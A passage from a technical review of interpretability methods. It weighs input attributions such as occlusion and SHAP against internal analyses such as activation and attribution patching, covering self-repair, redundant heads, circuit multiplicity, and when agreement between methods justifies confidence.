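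This is a worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attribution methods could tell them whether to raise or lower an input and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in nearly all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

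The theorem is about what can't be inferred from SHAP's scores, but it is easy to misreport. Sarpong and Commey take it to show that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP satisfies both. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to prompts. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to hold for discrete inputs with enough possible values, but tokens have no obvious order in which to move one slightly up or down.

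*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if these contain one group of correlated inputs. Scoring whole groups avoids this problem, which is another reason to identify the inputs that a component uses together.

The limit applies only to conclusions drawn from the scores alone, so more information can overcome it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on nearby inputs. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input. To detect whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when one input moves by up to $\delta$, $n$ runs at random points give a test with perfect specificity and

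$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten inputs that may act together, the estimated number of runs is about 20,000. The theorem also does not cover internal evidence, which could reduce the number of runs by showing which of the ten inputs share a component.

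### Conflicts between different quantities

In response to the disagreement problem, Sarpong and Commey argue that many of the conflicting methods compute different things. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline. For example, the gradient at a point needn't match a Shapley value, because the gradient measures a local rate of change and the Shapley value measures a share of a total change.

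This explains many of the conflicts above. For the max function, occlusion gives 0 and the Shapley value gives 1/2, and both are correct. Patching the component that reads both inputs would confirm that the two scores describe the same mechanism. But this doesn't justify every conflict. Two runs of the same method with the same settings should agree, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that someone can compute a score correctly and still be unable to answer their question with it.

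*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) gives an example from diffusion language models, which can revise their reasoning and their answer in any order. It compares two perturbation scores that measure influence in opposite directions between the answer and the same reasoning tokens. One score masks the answer and measures how the probability of each reasoning token changes. The other masks each reasoning token and measures the effect on the answer. The mean rank correlation between the scores was 0.115, and their top quarters overlapped by 30%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The study then used each score to choose which tokens to reset in order to correct an answer. Choosing the tokens that accounted for 80% of the total effect on the answer raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points over random sets of the same size, while the equivalent choice using the score from masking the answer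 did no better than random.

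## Errors of internal analysis that an input perturbation can expose

Suppose heads A and B both copy token $x$, and the output is $y = \max(A, B)$. Patching either head with its activation from a prompt without $x$ leaves $y$ at 1, because the other head still supplies the copy. Removing $x$ from the prompt eliminates both copies and lowers $y$ to 0. The token's occlusion score is therefore 1, while each head's patching score is 0. Occlusion can miss duplicate words in a prompt for the same reason, but here the duplication is inside the model, so a single edit to the prompt removes both copies.

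Comparing the sum of the head effects with the occlusion score helps to diagnose the problem, provided that both use the same baseline and the heads carry everything that reaches the output. Heads that cancel can have large effects of opposite sign, but in a linear model these still sum to the occlusion score. The sum is too small when the heads are redundant (0 against an occlusion score of 1) and too large when the output needs both heads.

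Redundancy can also occur within one head. Edin and colleagues give the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. The weights come from a softmax, which makes them add up to 1. If someone removes the first position's attention score, the second position's weight rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. Only removing both scores brings the output to 0. The gradient misses this too. For a score $a_1$ with weight $s_1$ and value $v_1$,

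$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_1} = s_1\Big(v_1 - \sum_k s_k v_k\Big) = 0.5\,(1 - 1) = 0,$$

where $z$ is the head's output. In a small Llama model, Edin and colleagues found that removing a head's two largest scores together often had more effect than the two separate removals added up. If a single earlier token had supplied the value at both positions, occluding that token would show its full effect.

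### Self-repair

In language models, later components often make up for part of what a patch removes, an effect called *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer during factual recall made another attention layer increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed it, although removing them still had a small effect on the logits. Even heads in the last layer showed it, though no later layer could respond. The final normalisation explains part of the self-repair, because it rescales whatever signal remains.

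Self-repair can be large. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), after ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, its output was 0.97 logits higher than expected from those heads' own contributions. The study also found self-repair in Pythia-410M after some heads' weights were rounded to 4 bits in a deliberately crude way, so other components can compensate for one that is damaged but not removed.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for the heads that compensate in the Mary and John circuit. They removed the three main name movers and scored every other head $u$ by how much the effect of removing it had grown:

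$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{name movers removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{name movers present}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output distribution. This score separated the eight documented backup name movers from the other heads with an ROC-AUC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665, and guessing would give 0.5. When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for a vision model, using disturbances of equal size that were unrelated to what the removed block had computed. The growth score was much less informative elsewhere. Over twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, its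 average rank correlation with measured repair was 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. In their account, some later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal releases that opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then set these neurons to values between their activation on the original statement ($\lambda = 1$) and on its opposite ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line,

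$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where a negative $\gamma_r$ marks a *counterweight*. They tested 81 components that promote or suppress words related to truth. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope and 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted two further values with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switches on only after the signal is lost would stay flat and then rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that they could test in the Mary circuit fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

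A linear model in which one head partly offsets another gives much the same patching results as the max function. Let $A = x$, $B = x - 0.8A$ and $y = A + B$, so that $y = 1.2$ when the token is present ($x = 1$). Patching A to 0 raises B to 1, so $y$ falls by only 0.2. Patching B to 0 also lowers $y$ by 0.2. Removing the token, or both heads, lowers $y$ by 1.2, three times the sum of the separate head effects. Gong and colleagues found a ratio of 1.9 for the name movers and their backups, which is compatible with either account. They also found that the backups' response grew steadily as they removed more name movers, which fits the linear account at least as well as a switch. On both accounts, patching one head at a time understates how much the group matters.

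The scale also shows why zeroing a component is hard to compare with editing the prompt. Replacing a statement with its opposite moves each of these components to $\lambda = -1$ on its own scale. Zeroing one moves it to $\lambda = 2m/\Delta$, where $m$ is the midpoint of its two activations and $\Delta$ is the difference between them. This value varies from prompt to prompt and becomes extreme when the two activations are close together.

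### When the gradient estimate fails

Attribution patching adds an error of its own. If a patch changes a component's activation by $\delta$, the output changes by

$$g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from nonlinearity in the layers after the component, and little from the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting an estimate with the component's own curvature made it worse.

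They fix this by computing the second term, which takes one extra backward pass. For large patches, they split the change into several smaller steps and correct each step. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
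| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual questions | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

A single correction overshot badly in Pythia-410M, and most of the error on factual questions remained even with five steps.

For example, attribution patching estimated the effect of one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, but its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Researchers can use the size of the correction relative to the first estimate, here $(0.404 - 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32$, to flag unreliable estimates before running a real patch, but this gives many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

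Even a perfect correction can only match the result of exact patching, which is zero for the duplicate attention scores above. Edin and colleagues change the gradient so that such scores do get credit. Zhang and Wang found that this method estimated single-head effects less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. That is unsurprising if the method gives credit to components that have little effect when removed separately, and Zhang and Wang accept that it has a different purpose.

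The prompt edit can check attribution patching's gradient estimates with almost no extra computation, because the method already runs the model on both prompts and so gives the true difference $f(x) - f(x')$. If the prompts differ in one token, the gradient estimate at that token's embedding should equal this difference, because replacing a token is the same as patching its embedding. A mismatch shows that the model is far from linear over this edit, but the estimates for single heads may still be usable, since swapping an embedding is a much larger change. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang measured a median error of 42.1% for the residual stream and 5.1% for heads.

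The accuracy of attribution patching can differ sharply between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports correlations between estimated and exact effects for two robot-control models, 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for $\pi_{0.5}$. In $\pi_{0.5}$, attribution patching got the sign wrong for the edit that reversed direction words, such as "left" and "right". At four layers, it estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching gave clearly negative effects, down to −0.35.

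This study measures error relative to a demonstration of the original task, and each patch restores an activation from the original instruction. A negative effect therefore means that restoring the activation brings the robot's action closer to the demonstration, as expected if the direction word matters. The gradient estimate implied that restoring it would do slight harm. Comparing the model's error on the two instructions would give the sign of the total effect without any patching. If reversing "left" raises the error but most layers' estimates imply that restoring "left" would raise it further, someone should check those estimates with real patches. Such a mismatch is only a warning, because a single layer's effect can have the opposite sign from the total. The study also can't show why the estimate fails in one of its two models, because the models differ in many ways.

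### Scores built for a different intervention

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested attribution scores against exact results for every connection type in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model's wiring is taken from a map of the real system and has 604 types of connection between cells. In ten trained versions of the model, Dhawan replaced the signal in each type in turn and measured how much two responses to moving patterns changed. The replacement was zero, the connection's average signal on other movies, or its signal during a contrasting movie.

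The table compares attribution patching, applied to connections, with the exact effects. The correlations are Spearman's, for the two responses separately.

| Baseline in the score | Baseline in the exact test | Response 1 | Response 2 | Share of the true top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 50.0% |
| Zero | Average signal | 0.190 | 0.062 | 48.5% |
| Average signal | Average signal | 0.884 | 0.860 | 65.5% |

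With the wrong baseline, the rank correlation fell almost to zero, but the score still distinguished the 20 most important connections from the rest with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.970 for the right baseline. Noise doesn't explain the difference, because repeats of the exact measurements correlated at 0.98 or better. A mismatched score can evidently find important connections, but its effect sizes hold only for the intervention it was built for. In a comparison between input attribution and internal analysis, a low rank correlation with a decent top-$k$ overlap may therefore be a sign of mismatched baselines.

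Measuring the exact effect of each connection was not enough to find a small working circuit. When Dhawan kept only the connections with the largest effects and set the rest to zero, the model needed a median of 320 connections to reproduce the direction and strength of motion in six of eight movies. A search that instead replaced the other connections with their average signal on the same movie succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of those 16 circuits contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. In the other 13, the replacement signals had carried the information about the movie. Reversing the movie's direction while holding the replacement signals fixed would expose this error, because those 13 circuits would still give the same answer.

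Replacement signals cause a similar problem in language models. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined the usual score for a circuit, which measures how closely its output matches the full model's when other signals replace everything outside the circuit. They checked, in pairs of equal-sized circuits, whether the one with the better score also agreed with the full model's answers more often on new prompts. Among circuits from four search methods, the better-scoring circuit agreed less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

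The score's accuracy depended heavily on the replacement signals. In one task, the model must complete a year with a later one. Among circuits that Geng and colleagues had altered by hand for this task, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors, so the replacements were at least part of the cause. Geng and colleagues' test on new prompts partly shares this weakness because it also fills in the rest of the model with signals from elsewhere.

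### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the Mary and John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. They found two circuits that each chose the right name over the wrong one 100% of the time with every other connection set to zero. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they share 96, or 4.1% of their combined connections. Further searches produced 20 good circuits with less and less in common. One circuit had only three connections, and searches still found good circuits after any one of the three was removed.

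Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task. They reject backup heads because those act only after the model is damaged, whereas each of these circuits can do the task by itself. But running a circuit by itself means zeroing the rest of the model, which is also damage, and Geng and colleagues show how much zeroing can distort a test.

Another reason for doubt is that accuracy was 46.2%, about the level of guessing, when Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else. That left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or connections outside both circuits interfere with it. In both cases, the second circuit does not keep the behaviour going when the first one fails.

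In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret similar observations in the opposite way. Niu is an author of both papers. They studied a task in which the model copies the token that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed sample, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different structures. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections, so a difference in structure is weak evidence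 of a difference in mechanism.

A check on six small transformers showed that the tests could detect a real difference. These models had learned two separate rules and used different components for each, and the same procedure found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. For the copying task, the transfer test could reliably detect accuracy differences of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests did not cover differences between token positions or between features within a component.

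The two papers partly disagree about what counts as a mechanism. Chen and colleagues have shown that there are many mechanisms if circuits with different connections count as different ones. But if circuits that respond alike to every relevant change count as one mechanism, the number is still unknown, because choosing the right name on ordinary prompts is a lenient test. A harder test would use the prompts in which Wang and colleagues repeated the right name, causing the full model to make errors. A circuit that still answers those prompts correctly doesn't reproduce the model's behavior. Two circuits that make the same errors as the model, on these and other edited prompts, would more plausibly be the same mechanism.

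Circuits for different tasks can also be too similar to explain a particular behaviour. When Li and Subramani identified circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks by averaging gradients between two prompts, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With relevance propagation, the difference was 5.4 points. If two prompts have nearly the same circuit but occlusion shows that their answers depend on quite different words, the circuit is too coarse to explain how the model uses those words.

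### Patching a single direction

Patching one direction in a component's activation space can produce an effect that the component doesn't normally have. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, $(u, w)$. The first is 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the counterfactual prompt, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second feeds straight into the output but is 0 on both prompts. Patching the whole component changes nothing. Now patch only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

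$$(1, 0) - \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) + \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12\right) = (0, -1).$$

The second coordinate has moved to −1, and the output has moved with it. The model never uses the route through the diagonal, but the diagonal appears to store and pass on the information that differs between the prompts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in 2023. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that explanations most people would accept would also count as illusions under that definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how the directions had been trained and tested. Ahmad and colleagues describe the claim as contested.

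Edits to the prompt can help show whether the model reaches a patched state in use. If $w$ stays near 0 over many natural edits, the model doesn't reach the patched state $(0,-1)$ in use. An edit's total effect on the output isn't enough to detect this, because the edit may move the output by the same amount through another component.

### Working through a disagreement

When an input attribution and an internal analysis disagree, it helps to run the easiest checks first, because they can make the later ones unnecessary.

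1. Use the same output metric, prompts and baseline on both sides. The activations for patching should come from the edited prompt that the input attribution used, and real patches should replace any gradient estimates that the conclusion depends on.
2. Repeat both measurements on fresh prompts or samples, and compare the gap between them with the spread.
3. Patch the suspected components one at a time and then together. A joint effect larger than the sum suggests redundancy or counterweights. Large effects of opposite sign that add up to the total suggest cancellation.
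4. Find an intervention that neither side has used and for which the two explanations predict different results. Write down both predictions, then run it.

On the prompts of Gong and colleagues, GPT-2 small preferred the right name by 2.57 logits. According to the circuit, replacing the second "John" with a third name should remove nearly all of this preference. The three name mover heads are supposed to turn that token's influence into an answer, yet removing all of them lowered the preference by only 0.28 logits. Either they contribute little, or other heads compensate for their removal.

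The baselines don't match, since removing a head differs from giving it activations from an edited prompt. Matching them may not close the gap, though. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads using prompts with a replaced name, they detected at most one of the three name movers, whichever metric they used. Noise is too small to explain the gap of about 2.3 logits, since the changes that Gong and colleagues report for their selected heads varied by less than 0.1 logits over four sets of prompts.

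The third check suggests redundancy or counterweights. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing them separately. The backups' direct contribution to the answer also rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits once the name movers were gone.

For the last check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups couldn't respond. If the name movers contribute little, the loss should be almost the same as from removing them alone. If the backups compensate for them, the loss should be up to 1.11 logits larger, which is the rise in the backups' contribution. It was 0.57 larger, with a spread of 0.09, bringing the total to 0.85, three times the original estimate of the name movers' importance. Holding the eight heads with the highest growth scores instead added 0.90 to the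 loss. Holding eight random heads added 0.27, but with a spread of 0.37, so this control is weak.

The name movers therefore matter more than removing them suggested, and other heads do compensate for their loss. With the backups held fixed, 1.72 logits of the preference remained. The backups' original contribution accounts for about 0.57 of that, leaving roughly 1.15 logits to trace through heads outside both groups.

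## Whether agreement justifies more confidence

A disagreement between an input attribution and an internal analysis gives researchers a reason to look for an error, while an agreement tempts them to stop looking. Suppose occlusion gives the second "John" in the Mary prompt a large score, and patching finds heads that read this token and affect the answer. Most people would then trust the claim that the token matters more than either result alone would justify. Three premises support them:

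1. Both methods bear on the same claim.
2. Each method gives a positive result more often when the claim is true than when it is false.
3. Their errors are largely independent.

If all three hold, the methods will rarely support the same false claim, so their agreement is evidence that the claim is true.

The argument comes from other sciences. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for measures of psychological traits. Researchers measure several traits by several methods, such as questionnaires and peer ratings, and tabulate the correlations. Scores for the same trait should correlate across methods (convergent validation). They should also correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, even when the same method produced both scores, because otherwise the method could be producing the correlations (discriminant validation).

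Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, treated this test as one case of a wider practice he called robustness analysis. Scientists derive or measure something in several ways that are at least partly independent, see what stays the same, and try to explain what doesn't. He took the term from the biologist Richard Levins, who compared differently simplified models of a population and trusted the results they shared.

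Wimsatt also gave a reason from engineering. If a conclusion depends on three steps, each with a 10% chance of error, it fails 27% of the time, but three independent arguments that each fail 10% of the time all fail only once in a thousand. Attribution graphs are like the first case, because their conclusions depend on the transcoder, the frozen attention patterns, the pruning and the feature labels. Occlusion needs little more than a baseline and an output metric, so it can be a useful check on them even though it makes errors of its own.

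### Working the numbers

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, set out the probabilities behind the argument. Let $H$ be the claim, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the results of the two methods. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg H \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \neg H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the two results are independent once we know whether $H$ is true, it equals the product of the two methods' separate ratios.

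Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true before anyone tests it. Each method gives a positive result for 80% of true claims (hits) and 30% of false ones (false alarms). One positive result has a likelihood ratio of $0.8/0.3 = 2.67$, which raises the probability to 0.73. A second, independent positive result raises the combined ratio to $2.67^2 = 7.1$ and the probability to 0.88. The table gives the results when the errors overlap.

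| Results | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Two positives, independent errors | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Two positives, overlapping errors | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Two positives, methods always err together | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| One positive and one negative, independent errors | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
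| One positive and one negative, overlapping errors | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The methods are equally accurate in every row, and only the overlap between their errors changes. In the rows where errors overlap, they correlate at about 0.4 when the claim is true and 0.5 when it is false. This correlation removes two thirds of the gain from the second positive result. If the methods always err together, the second result adds no evidence.

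Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share false alarms. Suppose they share every false alarm but miss true claims independently. The probability of two positives is then 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.30 if it is false, so the claim's probability after both is 0.68, lower than after one positive. The second positive lowers it because the second method would be certain to repeat the first one's false alarm if the claim were false, but might have missed the claim if it were true.

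The confidence that agreement justifies also depends on the claim's starting probability. A guess about one of thousands of sparse features might start at 10%, and two independent positive results would raise it to only 44%.

These rates are illustrative. To measure the real ones, someone would have to run both methods on many models with known mechanisms and count how often they failed together.

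### Two results, one claim

Occlusion scores provide evidence about tokens, and patching scores about components. If the claim is that the second "John" affects the answer through the S-inhibition heads, occlusion tests only whether the token has an effect. It would give the same score if the token affected the answer by any other route. Agreement between occlusion and patching therefore supports the claim that the token matters, but only patching provides evidence that its effect passes through those heads.

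The wording of papers can make it hard to tell whether two results support the same claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the mechanistic language in interpretability papers with the causal evidence behind it. Their main annotator was the language model Claude Opus 4.5, whose reported confidence in its ratings averaged 4.31 for claims whose wording went beyond the evidence and 4.94 for claims with no gap. Joshi and colleagues regard the gap between wording and evidence as a sign that the field hasn't settled on a vocabulary, and warn against citing it as proof that the findings are untrustworthy.

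Explanations that make different claims can look alike when judged by the same test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) examined six neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers by repeatedly choosing the next stop, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi explained their choices with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. All three are gradient attributions, so the study doesn't compare perturbation attribution with internal analysis. Afifi did use perturbation to test faithfulness, altering the location that an attribution ranked highest and checking whether the network changed its choice. It did so about half the time, and the three methods' average rates were within 0.02 of one another.

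Yet the methods attributed the choices to different inputs. For networks with an ordinary attention encoder, the plain gradient assigned about 60% of the credit to capacity and demand. Integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to time windows, and DeepLIFT gave the largest share to the group of inputs that includes the current state of the route. Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations.

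This result arose partly because the test altered whole locations, while the methods disagreed about which properties of a location mattered. If one method attributes a customer's importance to its demand and another attributes it to the delivery time, altering the whole customer will confirm both. Changing only the demand, or only the delivery time, would distinguish them. Repeating a single method would not. The plain gradient gave the same dominant group of constraints in at least 94% of comparisons between retrained copies of these networks, but integrated gradients contradicted that answer.

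### Each method has to work alone

If a method is as likely to support a false claim as a true one, its likelihood ratio is 1, and its agreement with another method gives no reason for more confidence. In Pando, for example, sparse-feature scores identified the deciding fields no better than guessing, so their agreement with another method on those models would have added no evidence.

Similarly, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that SHAP's agreement with an internal analysis may add no evidence. If both suggest that a higher income would help a loan applicant, SHAP's hit rate for that claim is, in the worst case, no higher than its false-alarm rate. The SHAP result can still be evidence for a different claim, such as how much income contributed compared with a stated baseline.

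*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) includes this requirement in its criteria for robust explanations. Each method must pass a test of its own, called explanation method robustness, before it is compared with another. Agreement between methods, called explanatory robustness, counts only after both have passed.

| Cases | One method | Two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Similar or identical | It explains similar cases similarly | They give the same explanation of the same case |
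| Clearly different | It explains them differently | Their explanations of different cases differ |

Let $X(z)$ be one method's explanation of an input and output $z$, and $\hat X(z)$ the other's. The requirements for two methods are

$$d\big(X(z_i), \phi(\hat X(z_i))\big) < \varepsilon, \qquad d'(z_i, z_j) > \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i), \phi(\hat X(z_j))\big) > \epsilon.$$

$d$ measures the distance between explanations, and $d'$ the distance between cases. The function $\phi$ converts one method's output into a form comparable with the other's. Researchers choose the tolerances to suit the context. The inequality on the right serves the same purpose as discriminant validation, because two methods that agree on everything may do so for the wrong reason. Since some different cases share an explanation, Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version that only requires such matches to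 be rare.

Popular methods fail these tests. Schuster and Boge cite experiments in which most saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, looked very similar for trained networks and untrained ones with random weights. In other experiments, adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of saliency map but not the network's prediction.

The criteria are harder to apply when comparing an input attribution with an internal analysis. Schuster and Boge mostly discuss saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, which all score inputs. Their example of $\phi$ turns Shapley values into a heatmap, which is much easier than turning the effects of attention heads into token scores. They also suggest comparing models mainly by their outputs. Two models with the same outputs but different mechanisms would then count as similar, and an internal analysis that correctly distinguished them would fail the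 test. They allow for measures that take the architecture into account, and comparing an input attribution with an internal analysis would need one.

They acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. The studies they cite show that failing the criteria makes an explanation less trustworthy, but not how much more trustworthy passing them makes it. They suggest measuring this on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known.

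### Where the errors overlap

Two methods can work in different ways and still make the same mistakes. Stegenga and Menon therefore distinguish two kinds of independence. Two pieces of evidence are *ontically* independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. They are *conditionally* independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one result doesn't help us predict the other. Only conditional independence justifies multiplying their likelihood ratios.

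Stegenga and Menon illustrate the difference with a murder case. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla, a neighbourhood of San Diego. Of these, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the other suspects. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Finding either trait in the murderer raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, but finding both lowers it to 33%, even though the tests for hair and blood have nothing in common. Stegenga and Menon don't suggest that such cases are common, only that using separate methods doesn't rule them out.

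A more familiar problem is that methods with a step in common can share its errors. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, after seeing it with both electron and light microscopes. Most scientists now consider it an artifact, and Stegenga and Menon trace the false agreement to a shared technique for preparing the samples.

A conclusion can be true even when the pieces of evidence for it share a weakness. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics pointed out that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained a little protein. The six results were therefore less independent than they looked, but the conclusion was right.

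Occlusion and patching can both give misleading results because of the edited prompt, the output metric or the baseline. If two passages state the same fact and the edit deletes only one, both methods can make it look as though the model ignores the deleted passage. Both will also miss competition from any name that the logit difference leaves out. If the baseline is a vector of zeros, both can overstate the importance of what it replaces, because the zeros themselves can disrupt the model.

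In the extreme case, one method replaces a token and the other patches its embedding. These are the same experiment, so they are certain to agree, and their agreement doesn't justify more confidence. Fitting one method to the other's results can also make them agree. For example, AT2's coefficients are fitted to the ablation effects that they predict.

A disagreement between scores means little unless they use the same metric, baseline and prompts, but sharing these choices makes agreement less informative.

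Still, the two methods don't share all their errors. Occlusion can reveal an effect that patching misses because the heads producing it are redundant, and patching can reveal heads whose effects cancel out. Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption does no harm if it is well established. For example, occlusion and patching both assume that the software runs the model correctly, but this is no reason to discount their agreement. Low correlations between methods, like those in *Thought Anchors*, are not evidence that the methods' errors are independent, because methods that measure different things also correlate weakly.

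Researchers can introduce another overlap by choosing which results to report. According to *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), reviewers often hold back a paper until it includes a second, convergent result. That gives researchers a reason to keep trying until they get one. Suppose a researcher has one positive result and tries up to four baselines with the second method, stopping at the first that agrees. With the rates above and independent tries, at least one baseline will agree 99.8% of the time if the claim is true and 76% of the time if it is false. The agreement then raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.78 instead of 0.88. Readers could make this correction if researchers reported every attempt.

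### Knowing which input matters, but not how

Some claims are so broad that almost any method would support them, such as the claim that names matter to the answer in the Mary prompt. If each method gives a positive result for 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones, two independent positives raise the probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to only 0.59.

Even more specific agreement about the input may not identify the mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. In networks like these, many explanations would remain possible even if analyses agreed about which inputs matter.

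Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers need explicit rules for getting from such results to claims about mechanisms. They start from the point that every result depends on how someone measured it, and then separate five questions:

1. Is the mechanism best described in terms of neurons, features, circuits or something else?
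2. Does the model use the information that a component represents?
3. What does the component do with it?
4. How do the components depend on one another?
5. What stays the same across prompts, training runs and models?

Researchers may revisit their choice of description after answering the other questions. If a token has a large occlusion score and patching a head that reads it changes the answer, the two results help determine what the model uses but reveal little about what the head does. For example, the S-inhibition heads could have been passing on the repeated name or its position, and only further patching distinguished these possibilities.

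Hu and colleagues draw their warnings from neuroscience. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. The immediate disruption reflects both the loss of that region's function and effects on other regions.

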